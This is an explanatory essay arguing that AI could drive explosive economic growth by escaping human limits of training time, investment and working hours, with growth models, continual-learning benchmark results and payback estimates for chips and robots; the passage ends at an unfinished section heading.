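# Explosive economic growth from AI: the argument that machines escape the human limits of training time, investment and working hours

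## What does the argument claim, and why does human labour limit growth today?

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more. At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years. According to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and has doubled every 20 to 30 years, so explosive growth would be about ten times faster.

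Some economists and AI researchers think AI could cause explosive economic growth, and one of their main reasons is that it could remove human limits on the supply of labour. Economies grow slowly partly because factories can't produce workers as they produce machines. A person takes about twenty years to raise and train, no investor can build or buy one, and most people work about eight hours a day. If AI and robots could match people at the work that growth depends on, the supply of labour could grow as fast as factories could build machines, and output might double every year or so.

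Output is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. For the whole world, economists call this gross world product. Capital means produced things that help to make other things, such as machines, buildings, chips and robots. Labour is the work that people do. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, which is about 23 years at 3% annual growth and about 2.6 years at 30%.

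An input to production is "accumulable" if spending output on it raises its supply. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base their whole case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* on AI turning labour into an accumulable input. A firm that wants another lathe can use some of this year's revenue to buy one, and a toolmaker will build it. If the firm needs another welder, it can hire one from a rival or train a novice, but neither adds to the number of people in the economy.

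People in this debate measure growth in different ways. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, counts physical output (steel, electricity, machinery) and does not convert it into gross domestic product, because the prices needed to do so would collapse once machines made everything. Binder's headline figure, a doubling roughly every year, is therefore not quite a forecast of official GDP growth.

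### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this.

1. Production needs both capital and labour. Adding more of one while the other stays fixed brings smaller and smaller gains.
2. Capital is accumulable. Labour, today, is not.
3. Three facts explain why labour is not. It takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker; no investor can pay for extra workers to come into existence and then collect the return; and each worker puts in about eight hours a day.
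4. The slow growth of labour therefore holds back the growth of output, however much people would like to invest.
5. AI and robots could come to match people, at no higher cost, on the growth tasks: making machines, energy, buildings and chips, and doing research.
6. Such artificial workers (the software, the chips and, where the job needs one, the robot body) would escape all three limits. Factories could build them quickly, investors could pay for them and profit, and they could work almost around the clock.
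7. The workforce could then grow as fast as the machines themselves, and output could double in the time the economy takes to build a second copy of its machines and artificial workers. If that time is a year or two, growth is explosive.

Few economists would dispute that adding machines without adding workers leads to diminishing returns. They disagree about whether machines will ever do enough of the work to avoid this, and about how long it takes to copy the machines. On the first question, Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

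One can doubt that AI will cause explosive growth while being quite optimistic about the technology. *The Great Inflection?* is a written debate between Matt Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu, a research scientist, about AI that can perform most or all human tasks. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance once such AI does the vast majority of the work, while Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. Clancy is doubtful partly because growth may be held back by bottleneck tasks, which are essential but which machines cannot do. He also questions the method, because economists built their models to explain growth of about 2% a year, and a simplification that is harmless at that rate may cause large errors at 20%.

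### Why machines alone are not enough

Davidson imagines someone making a billion excellent laptops and giving them to the workers who would benefit most. World output would rise. A second billion would help somewhat less, and after ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because a laptop needs a person to use it and the number of people has not changed.

The usual way to put numbers on this is the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula that relates output to its inputs:

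$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, and $A$ is the level of technology, meaning how much output the economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. In a competitive economy where the exponents add up to one, each exponent equals the share of output that goes to that input. The economist Anton Korinek noted on the podcast Clearer Thinking that about two-thirds of output goes to labour. That leaves about one third for capital.

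If the number of machines doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only about 26% (a factor of $2^{1/3}$). Average output per machine falls to 63% of its previous level, because each machine has half as many workers. Doubling output by adding machines alone takes eight times as many machines, and raising it tenfold takes a thousand times as many.

If the number of workers doubles along with the number of machines, output doubles too, since $2^{1/3} \times 2^{2/3} = 2$, and the new machines are exactly as productive as the old ones. We would expect this even without the formula, because adding an identical copy of every factory and office, with its own equipment and staff, would double production. The copies would also need land, ore and energy, so the reasoning weakens as those run short, and Erdil and Besiroglu count these resources among the main uncertainties.

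The formula also assumes that extra machines can make up for missing workers fairly easily. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which Cobb–Douglas fixes at one. If the true figure is lower, doubling the machines alone adds less than 26% to output, and human labour limits growth more than the example suggests. That would strengthen the argument's account of today's economy, but it would also mean that any task that still needed people would hold back growth more.

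The formula doesn't determine how fast output grows. Doubling every input doubles output, but growth would not be explosive if building the second set of machines and artificial workers took thirty years. The speed depends on how much of its output the economy reinvests and on payback time, which is how long a machine must work to earn back its cost.

### Where the human limit comes from

The world's population grows by only about 1% a year, as the interviewer Rob Wiblin noted in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 conversation with the independent researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman explained, in line with the arithmetic above, that each additional factory is worth less because it leaves fewer workers per factory. Larger families would not change this much, because Besiroglu estimates that human biology caps population growth at a mid-single-digit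 percentage a year. Even at 4%, the workforce would take almost 18 years to double.

For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output slowly increased the supply of labour, according to Davidson (2021) in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. More output meant more food, which allowed more children to survive. The larger population supplied more workers and more new ideas, so growth gradually sped up. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. After this change, known as the demographic transition, higher output no longer increased the supply of labour. Growth stopped accelerating within a few decades and has been roughly steady in the most advanced economies ever since.

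The timing fits the theory well, but a single historical turning point is weak evidence, and Davidson acknowledges that the figures for early periods are highly uncertain. Many economic historians instead see the Industrial Revolution as a one-off structural change. If they are right, there is less reason to expect AI to restart an old process, though the example with machines and workers would still hold.

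Binder sees the low rate of reinvestment in the present economy as a sign that labour limits growth. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. There is little reason to build another factory without workers to staff it. People surely do some of that consuming simply because they like to, so the figure alone cannot measure how much labour limits growth. But it does suggest that Americans could invest much more if returns were higher.

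Labour is also not the only limit on growth. Income per person in the leading economies has risen by about 2% a year for well over a century. Population growth cannot explain a rise per person, so economists credit most of it to better technology, the $A$ in the formula. Several East Asian economies managed double-digit growth for a time with ordinary human workforces, in large part by catching up with methods already in use elsewhere. Defenders of the argument can reply that ideas also come from people, so a slowly growing population limits research as much as it limits manufacturing. Binder goes further, arguing that an economy that can build its own workers can grow by building more of them, without any new ideas.

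The three facts in premise 3 limit growth in different ways. The inability to invest in workers ties the growth of the workforce to population. The twenty years of upbringing and training would still matter without that obstacle, because even lavish spending on new workers would pay off only a generation later. Lengthening the eight-hour day would give the economy more labour only once, because round-the-clock work leaves no further hours to add.

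### A jump, faster growth, or growth that keeps accelerating

People who predict that AI will "speed up growth" may mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

Suppose AI takes over a large share of all work and output rises tenfold over eight years, after which growth drops back to 3% a year. Economists call this a level effect because output ends up permanently higher but grows no faster than it used to. Growth during those eight years still averages 33% a year, which counts as explosive under most definitions.

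A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. At 30% a year, output goes from 100 to 130 to 169, and it keeps doubling every 2.6 years for as long as materials and energy last.

In the most extreme case, the growth rate keeps rising. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5 and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the pattern must break before the 40 years are up. Critics object to models that predict such infinities, and Davidson lists this among the main objections.

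Which of these follows depends on what the artificial workers do, and Erdil and Besiroglu give a separate argument for each case. A burst of automation over a short period produces a surge in growth that may be temporary. If artificial workers multiply alongside other machines while technology stands still, growth is faster but steady, because doubling both inputs doubles output and so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Growth accelerates only if the artificial workers also do research, so that $A$ rises with their numbers and doubling the inputs more than doubles output. The economists Trammell and Korinek make a similar distinction in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research would hasten the change but might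 not bring it about alone.

The argument from the three limits needs only the steady version. It does not require machines that make ever better machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive in any year when world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Recovery from a disaster doesn't count under this definition, but a short boom can. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu used a stricter definition that excludes short booms, requiring growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade.

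### Where the idea comes from

Economists have understood since at least David Ricardo in 1821 that machines able to replace workers outright could transform wages and population. The modern argument about growth owes most to the economist Robin Hanson, who announced an early version in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The finished paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), added machines that can replace people to an ordinary growth model and found growth about ten times faster. Two of the three limits already disappear in that model, because the machine population grows as fast as the demand for labour requires, and whoever pays to create a machine worker recovers the money from its wages.

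Hanson gave the plainest early statement of the argument in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He calls human time and attention the economy's "one permanent shortage". His first reason to expect faster growth is that building a capable machine takes far less time than breeding, rearing and educating a person. Training the machines would add little delay, because a firm could train a few intensively and copy the best.

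In 2021, Davidson linked the idea to the long history of growth and put at least a 10% probability on AI driving explosive growth this century. Shulman added engineering and prices in interviews in 2023 and 2024, asking how soon a chip or a robot would earn back its cost. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* separated the physical build-out from progress in software and argued that the build-out would be slower, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one but needs years to produce millions of robots. In 2026, Binder held technology fixed, apart from the automation itself, and estimated the doubling time from government records of what each American industry buys from the others. Binder also gave the most compact version of the central claim, that "you cannot manufacture new workers".

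It is less clear who first presented training time, investment and working hours together as limits. Shulman touches on all three in the 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, but at different points. He mentions the 168-hour week and the roughly twenty years of schooling behind a PhD in one place, and discusses how soon a robot pays for itself much later. RethinkX, a think tank that promotes humanoid robots, does compare robots with people in a single list in its undated article *How much should we invest in humanoid robotics?* The list covers the time and cost of producing each and the hours each can work in a day. However, the cost of raising a child is not quite the same point as the absence of anyone who can invest in one, and nothing indicates that the list was the first of its kind.

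## How long does it take to produce one more skilled worker?

### From birth to skilled work

A child born in 2026 who leaves school at eighteen can start full-time work in 2044, or in 2048 after a four-year degree. A future surgeon born that year may not operate unsupervised until the late 2050s. People also keep learning for years after they start work. In a rough calculation, Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, assumes that people spend twenty years as novices and then twenty as experts.

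Training alone can be much quicker, but retraining a mechanic as a welder only moves a worker from one trade to another. The world's working-age population, like the population as a whole, grows by roughly 1% a year. Even a sudden baby boom would not change that before the 2040s, because almost everybody who will be working in 2040 is already alive.

A simple formula shows how the lag limits growth. Suppose each worker leaves $R$ workers to the next generation, and a generation takes $T$ years. The workforce is then $R$ times as large after $T$ years and $R^2$ times as large after $2T$, so it grows at the rate

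$$g = \frac{\ln R}{T}$$

| Successors per worker ($R$) | Years to produce them ($T$) | Growth of the workforce per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 25 | 1% | 70 years |
| 2 | 25 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 4 | 25 | 5.5% | 12.5 years |
| 2 | 5 | 14% | 5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 69% | 1 year |

These rates compound continuously, so 69% a year is the same as doubling every year. The top row roughly describes today's world. For $R=2$, every couple would need four children who all grow up to work. For $R=4$, they would need eight, which is close to the biological ceiling that Besiroglu describes.

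Larger families raise the growth rate only a little, because it depends on the logarithm of $R$, the number of successors per worker. If the lag is 25 years, each worker would need about 700 successors for the workforce to grow by 30% a year. Two successors per worker would produce the same growth only if the lag fell to 2.6 years.

Shorter schooling by itself would give the workforce only a one-time increase. If everyone started work two years earlier, the workforce would grow by about 5%, since a working life lasts around forty years. After that it would grow at the old rate, unless people also had children sooner.

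### One training run, many copies

AI developers train a large model once, over some months, and can then run as many copies as they have chips for. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that developers commonly use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. At 30 chips per copy, a cluster of 30,000 chips used to train a model could then run a thousand copies of it. Another thousand copies would require another 30,000 chips but no further training.

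Each new chip or robot can therefore arrive already trained, so $T$ in the formula above becomes the time it takes to build the hardware. When a developer finishes a better model, existing chips can often run it straight away, whereas a human workforce updates its skills partly by replacing people as they retire.

Developers can also spend far more on a training run than anyone would spend on educating a person, because one run serves every copy. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that developers routinely train models on material that would take a person millennia to work through. He doesn't expect the benefits to grow in proportion to the training. University and graduate degrees can double and then quadruple a person's wages, and he thinks a vastly better-educated worker might plausibly earn 4 to 16 times as much as a typical holder of a graduate degree, but surely not 10,000 times as much. The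 argument about copying doesn't depend on any such gain, since it requires only that models match skilled people.

Adding machine workers still takes some time. Companies have to make the chips and robots, and building the factories takes years. Developing a new model takes longer than the training run because researchers must first collect data and test designs, but this delays the arrival of better workers, not the copying of existing ones. Firms also have to fit a model to a particular job by connecting it to their systems, checking its work and teaching it how they do things.

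### Why twice the chips could give four times the output

Erdil and Besiroglu go further in their article for Epoch AI. They argue that a property of AI they call "train once, deploy many" gives it increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

Their argument starts from the choice AI developers face between spending more computing power on training a model and spending more on running it. Up to a point, more of one makes up for less of the other. For example, a developer can train a small model for unusually long so that it takes less computing power to run. Or the developer can have a less thoroughly trained model reason at greater length, or generate many answers and keep the best.

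Let $M$ be the computing power that goes into making the model, $I$ the computing power that goes into running it, and $f(M,I)$ the output. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work, so that output is proportional to $I$. They also assume that a developer who divides training by some factor $x$ can keep output the same by multiplying running by $x^c$:

$$f(M, I) = f\left(\frac{M}{x},\; I x^c\right)$$

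Setting $x = M$ turns the right-hand side into $f(1, I M^c)$. Since output is proportional to the computing power that goes into running the model, it follows that

$$f(M, I) \propto I M^c$$

A developer with twice as many chips can double both $M$ and $I$, which multiplies output by $2^{1+c}$. Output therefore more than doubles if $c$ is positive. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that $c$ is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling the chips would quadruple output. If $c$ were 0.5, it would multiply output by about 2.8.

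Human workers have no equivalent advantage. Doubling both the number of people and the number of schools doesn't make each person better educated. A larger human population can still gain from having more researchers, but AI workers could also do research, so a larger AI population would gain in both ways.

The result has limits, most of which Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. Developers can usually trade computation spent on training against computation spent on running models only across a few factors of ten. This limit matters less, because a developer that doubles both keeps the ratio between them the same. A harder limit is that every piece of work needs some minimum amount of computation, so models can't become more efficient forever. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect increasing returns for only a limited number of doublings.

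They also leave out falling prices. If AI produced four times as much legal advice, clients would probably pay less for each piece. The fourfold figure also applies to work done on computers. Better training may make a robot more dexterous, but it won't let one arm lift two engine blocks at once.

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate the effect on growth with an imaginary economy in which chips make more chips. Half the chips train the model and half run it, no chip wears out, and all output goes into new chips. With $c=1$, their equations imply that the first doubling takes about 1.05 arbitrary units of time, and the next three take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30.

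Each doubling of the chips eventually raises the growth rate by a factor of about 1.4. The article's informal explanation gives a factor of two, because it assumes that doubling the chips also doubles training. But training builds up over time and falls behind a stock of chips that is growing ever faster. Growth still speeds up without anyone inventing a better chip or algorithm, which qualifies the usual view that growth would accelerate only if AI also did research.

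### Can AI learn on the job?

Copying an AI model is useful only if the model has the skill needed, and people learn many skills at work. Economists call know-how that people can't fully put into words "tacit knowledge". Ide gives the example of investment banking, where filling in a financial model is largely routine, but turning the result into advice takes judgement about which model to use and which numbers look wrong. People mostly learn this judgement by working alongside someone who has it. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

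AI systems are at a disadvantage here because most stop learning in the ordinary sense when training ends. Their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Later lessons go into notes or records of past work, which the surrounding software shows them again when they need it. In 2026, several groups tested how well this works.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one field, the system had to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where some prices were in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the researchers reorganised the database. They ran each system with and without its experience of the earlier problems, and measured how much of the possible improvement that experience produced.

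The best system, which simply kept the full history of its work in view, achieved 25.4%. Systems with specially designed memories did no better. Some failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. On a set of epidemiological problems, the best system learned almost nothing. Asawa and colleagues used models from the first months of 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, so these figures may understate what AI can now do.

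*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its agent, which also had fixed weights, stored lessons from verdicts on its work and from later corrections. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on its first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only consult a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. Feedback from a knowledgeable supervisor seems to help a good deal, as it does with people.

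The assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) are closer to ordinary professional work. Experts wrote 120 series of five assignments, with later assignments building on earlier ones. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in the company's coding tool, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with a second attempt after feedback. These results are weak evidence about learning, because a system had to satisfy every item on a checklist, about 27 per assignment on average, and one failure ended the series. According to the paper, isolating the effect of retained knowledge would take a separate comparison in which the system's memory is blank at the start of each series.

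*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether experience makes a system better at work it has never seen, using puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. The researchers mostly used small models and penalized each one for hints and wrong answers. When they told the stronger of their two main models to save a program for each type of puzzle, its penalties fell by 74% on familiar types but did not fall measurably on new ones. When they updated the weaker model's weights instead, its penalties fell by 57% on familiar types and by 29% on new ones.

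A model can store solutions in notes, but changing its weights seems to do more for its general ability. However, the weaker model learned by imitating the stronger one, which had read expert instructions. The researchers also tried updating the weights using trial and error or the model's own answers, but these attempts failed. The result is therefore better evidence that a model can learn from a more capable one than that it can teach itself.

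### What copying does to the objection

Binder replies that remote office work, like manual trades, depends on tacit knowledge, so an AI that can do nearly all such office work must already be good at acquiring that knowledge. Binder also suspects that less of it is missing from the text and video used in training than the objection assumes. Once one AI has learned a skill, its owner can copy that AI as often as needed.

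Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person needs 5,000 hours of practice to master a machine. At 2,000 hours a year that takes two and a half years, and every later apprentice must spend the same time. Now suppose robots learn ten times more slowly and need 50,000 hours. A hundred robots practising day and night would accumulate that in three weeks if they could pool their experience perfectly, and no later robot would have to repeat it.

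Perfect pooling is an optimistic assumption, and Binder says only that training across many copies would help if it proves feasible. Lenton and colleagues found some early support for pooling when they trained a single model on the work of two or four users at once, each with different puzzles. The model got better at unfamiliar puzzles as the number of users rose.

Copying helps less with knowledge that applies in only one place. An AI has to learn on site how a firm records its prices or which of its machines tends to overheat, and may have to learn again when things change. But once one copy has learned this, the firm can add others that already know it, whereas each new human hire has to learn it from scratch.

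The 2026 tests are therefore mainly evidence about when AI could match skilled workers. They show that systems learn unevenly from experience, which is a good reason to doubt that a newly trained model can take over any job. They are much weaker evidence that the thousandth artificial worker would take as long to train as the first.

### What happens to human experts in the meantime

Until AI can do the experts' work as well, the economy will still need people with long experience. Ide argues that automating beginners' work could slow growth by interfering with how those people learn. In the model, which Ide revised substantially in 2026, each expert needs several novices to carry out routine tasks, and a novice who works for an expert acquires that expert's skill. The most skilled experts each pass their skill on to several people, so average skill rises from one period to the next. Output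 eventually grows each period by the factor

$$1+g = n^{\theta}$$

where $n$ is the number of novices per expert and $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when more experts are far above the rest.

If machines take over some of the novices' tasks and do them better, output rises immediately. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices end up working for less skilled experts. They learn less, and later have less to teach. In the revised version's main case, the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been, although neither the number of novices' jobs nor the number of experts falls.

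In Ide's numerical illustration, $\theta$ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth falls from about 30% per period to about 10%. Output jumps by 68% at first, but three periods later it is slightly lower than it would have been without automation.

Those numbers illustrate the mechanism. In the 2025 version, Ide estimated that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would reduce annual US growth by about 0.05 percentage points, from a starting rate of 2%, and that automating 30% would reduce it by about 0.35 points. Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they leave out any new junior jobs or faster innovation that AI might bring.

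But if machines need much less supervision than novices do, an expert may be able to run more projects at once and take on more beginners in total. Ide thinks displacement has been the stronger effect so far, and cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. Ide acknowledges, though, that the study doesn't track where the affected junior workers went next, and the argument depends on that.

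Ide's model always keeps a human expert in charge of production, so it describes a partly automated economy. If AI learned to do experts' work within a few years of taking over beginners' work, a decline in human skill would have little time to affect output. The danger is greater if automation stalls halfway for a generation. Chipmakers and toolmakers might then still depend on senior engineers, but many of the candidates for those jobs would have trained under weaker mentors.

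## Why can money buy more machines but not more people?

Long training would hold back growth less if investors could respond to a shortage of workers by paying for more of them, as they can with machines. An investor who buys a machine owns it and keeps what it earns. Parents, employers and governments also spend heavily on raising and training workers, but they mostly don't keep what those workers earn, because workers own their own labour.

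### Employers and lenders

Suppose a hospital trains a doctor in skills that every other hospital can use. Rival hospitals will then offer the doctor a wage that reflects those skills, and the first hospital must match it or lose the doctor. The economist Gary Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, showed that in a perfectly competitive labour market, pay rises by the full value of such general training, so the employer gains nothing from it. Firms will therefore provide it only if the trainees bear the cost, which they do by accepting lower wages while they learn:

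$$W_0 = MP_0 - k$$

Here $W_0$ is the trainee's wage, $MP_0$ is the value of what the trainee produces during training, and $k$ is what the firm spends on teaching. An apprentice who produces $30,000 worth of work in a year and costs $10,000 to teach would earn $20,000.

Real labour markets are not perfectly competitive. Acemoglu and Pischke showed in *Structure of wages and investment in general training* that firms will pay for some general training if it raises workers' productivity by more than it raises their wages, which can happen, for example, when skilled workers find it harder to change jobs. If a course adds $10,000 a year to a worker's output but only $6,000 to the worker's pay, the employer keeps the other $4,000 a year for as long as the worker stays. Firms therefore have a reason to train the people they employ, but training doesn't add anyone to the workforce.

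The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Role of Government in Education* (1955) that vocational training is an investment just like a machine, since the student gives up wages and pays fees now in return for higher earnings later. But training is harder to finance with a loan, because a bank can't seize and sell a doctor who stops repaying a medical school loan, as it could a building. Friedman added that people would be poor security even in a society that allowed slavery, because their output depends on their cooperation. Earnings also vary widely, so a lender would have to charge every student a high interest rate to cover the losses on those who never repaid.

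Friedman thought the result was serious underinvestment in skills. He and Simon Kuznets had estimated that American professionals in the 1930s needed to earn at most 70% more than other workers to cover the extra cost of their training, but they earned two to three times as much. Some of the difference probably reflected greater natural ability, but Friedman and Kuznets concluded that ability came nowhere near explaining all of it.

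Friedman's remedy was to let investors buy a share of a student's future earnings, much as they buy shares in a company. He saw no legal obstacle, though he acknowledged the arrangement was economically equivalent to "partial slavery". He suspected that such contracts were rare mainly because tracking people's incomes for decades is so expensive. A government could do this more cheaply through the tax system, so he suggested that it might make the investments instead. According to *Milton Friedman and the finance of higher education*, this was the first worked-out proposal for repayments that depend on income. Australia and Britain now run student loans on a similar principle. These loans help more people train for skilled work, but they don't increase the number of people.

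### Why parents don't respond to high wages

Only parents can add to the number of people, and they don't receive their children's wages. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2013), in *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility*, illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme example. Adults live for two periods, can work only in the first, and care only about their own consumption. Children cost money and parents have no claim on their children's income, so nobody has children. When the adults grow old, there are no workers to run the machines they bought with their savings, and output falls to zero. They would all have been better off if couples had had children.

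A contract in which the child promised to repay the cost of its upbringing could solve this, but an unborn child can't sign one and a grown child has no reason to. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt contrast this with education, where students could pay for their own training if they could borrow freely.

If the law gave parents an amount $\omega$ from each child's wages, and a child cost $\theta$ to raise, having a child would earn a return of $\omega/\theta$. Parents would compare this with the return on ordinary savings, and high wages would encourage births just as high lathe prices encourage making more lathes. In most countries, though, the law has shifted control over children's income from parents to the children themselves.

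Parents usually want children for their own sake, and Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's full model allows for this. In that model, births are too low only if parents would like to take more from their children, or give them less, than the law permits. A couple who gladly leave a large inheritance want neither. The theory therefore doesn't prove that every country with a low birth rate has too few children, but it explains why a labour shortage gives nobody a financial reason to produce more workers.

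State pensions don't solve the problem, because retired people live partly on the contributions of other people's children, whether or not they raised any themselves. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt find that subsidies for births, or pensions that rise with the number of children, could correct the incentive. Several European governments already subsidise children. But a subsidy works only if parents choose to have more children, and those children take two decades to reach working age.

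### What rich societies do invest in people

In rich countries, higher output stopped leading to more people after the demographic transition. When Schoonbroodt and Tertilt wrote, women were having about 1.4 children each in Germany and 1.3 in Italy, well below the roughly two needed to keep a population steady. One common explanation is that raising children takes a lot of time, and parents give up more income for each hour of it as wages rise.

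Davidson notes that the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century. In the growth models Davidson finds most convincing, this would also slow the growth of income per person, because there would be fewer new researchers. So without AI, labour may limit growth more than it does now.

Rich societies spend a lot on making existing workers more productive. Becker counts schooling, medical care and even vitamins as investments in people. But such investment is hard to scale up. Education takes up the student's time, and Friedman lists the wages a student gives up among the main costs. Those wages rise as the economy grows, so education doesn't get cheaper the way mass-produced goods do. Each extra year of study also tends to raise productivity by less than the one before. Davidson reports that in standard growth models, even reinvesting output in both machines and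 skills is not enough to sustain growth, because both bring diminishing returns.

Better health can lengthen working lives, but there is a limit. Migration can add workers to a country much faster. A country can recruit thousands of nurses or engineers in a year, and many of them will produce far more than they could have at home. But the countries they leave lose those workers, so the world has the same number as before.

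### How soon would an artificial worker pay for itself?

A company could buy an artificial worker, keep everything it earned, borrow against it and sell it. Investors would then ask of a worker what they already ask of a lathe:

$$\text{payback time} = \frac{\text{price}}{\text{value of a year's work} - \text{yearly running costs}}$$

Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the example of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000 at the time. He estimates that it performs about as many calculations per second as a human brain, though it has less memory. If it could do the work of a professional paid $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours.

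Binder makes a similar calculation for a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start with a $100,000 robot and a job that pays $50,000 a year. They assume the robot can do five times as much work as the employee because it hardly ever stops, and subtract $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and maintenance.

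| Artificial worker | Price | Value of work | Running costs | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip (Shulman) | $30,000 | $100 an hour | none counted | 12.5 days |
| Robot (Binder) | $30,000 | $30 an hour | none counted | 6 weeks |
| Robot (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | $100,000 | $250,000 a year | $25,000 a year | just over 5 months |

All three calculations assume that the machine can already do the job and works almost continuously. Binder also assumes mass production. *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, from Binder's technical series, puts the current price of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000, the same robot would take about nine months to pay for itself.

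A robot also needs computing power to control it, and that cost is much harder to predict. Binder estimates that a server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and could run more than a hundred artificial workers. Binder calculates that the server would pay for itself in about a week, but I get closer to three weeks if it replaces 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour. The number of workers per server depends on how much computation it takes to match a brain, and plausible estimates of that differ by a factor of 10,000. If each worker needed a hundred times as much computation as Binder assumes, the server would take more than five years to pay for itself, and its owner might want to replace the chips before then.

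Suppose the robot in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example did only half as much useful work, worth $125,000 a year, and still cost $45,000 a year to run. It would earn $80,000 a year after running costs and take 15 months to pay back its $100,000 price. Whether it was a good investment would then depend on how long it lasted. Over five years it would earn $400,000, enough to replace itself and buy three more. Over two years it would earn $160,000, enough to replace itself with $60,000 left over. If it wore out after one year, its owner would lose money. With the original figures, even a robot that lasted only a year would earn more than twice its price.

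### Why a six-week payback does not mean a six-week doubling

Binder expects a fully automated economy to take about a year to double. The number of Binder's robots would grow much faster if prices and wages never changed and the owners spent everything the robots earned on more robots. It would double about once a month, rather than every six weeks, because each new robot would start earning immediately. In a year, it would grow more than 6,000-fold.

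Part of the difference is that the payback calculation includes only the cost of the worker. To double output, an economy must also build a second set of the factories, power stations and machines that the workers use, and these cost far more than the workers. Binder finds that even if robots and chips were free, the economy's maximum growth rate would be only slightly higher.

A rush to build would also make machines more expensive. Shulman's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. It had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. A chipmaker normally recovers the cost of its factories over many years. If TSMC had needed to recover that $100 billion in one year instead of, say, five, it would have needed roughly $80 billion more revenue that year and had to more than double its prices. Shulman thinks buyers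 could afford a large increase. Even at $60,000, his chip would pay for itself in 25 days.

Solar panels present a similar problem. Shulman says that the best panels take less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and about two-thirds of a year in very sunny places. But these figures spread the energy used to build the panel factory over many years of production. A country that wanted to double its production within a year would have to use much of that energy at the start.

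Binder expects the same kind of pressure throughout the economy. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that robot owners wouldn't have to wait for their robots to earn the money to build more, because such high returns would attract outside investors. At first, the number of robots could therefore grow as fast as factories could build them. A short payback time is good evidence that people would want to build artificial workers quickly, but it isn't evidence of how quickly they could build them.

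The value of each artificial worker would also fall as their numbers grew. An hour's work is worth $30 today partly because workers are scarce relative to machines. In the Cobb–Douglas formula from the first section, one extra worker adds

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = \frac{2}{3}A\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{1/3}$$

to output. If the number of workers rises eightfold while the stock of other machines stays the same, each extra worker is worth half as much, and a six-week payback becomes twelve weeks. If the number rises a thousandfold, each is worth a tenth as much and takes more than a year to pay for itself.

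Investors could avoid this by building other machines too. In *Robotic versus traditional capital complementarity and economic growth*, Bucci, Prettner and Saadaoui (2025) model a fully automated economy that has to divide its investment between robots and AI, and traditional equipment such as assembly lines. Investors seeking the highest return would buy robots only until another assembly line became an equally good investment. The first buyers might recover their money in six weeks, but later buyers would wait longer. Human workers would also compete with the robots, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would reduce labour's share of output.

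### Would anyone be entitled to own the workers?

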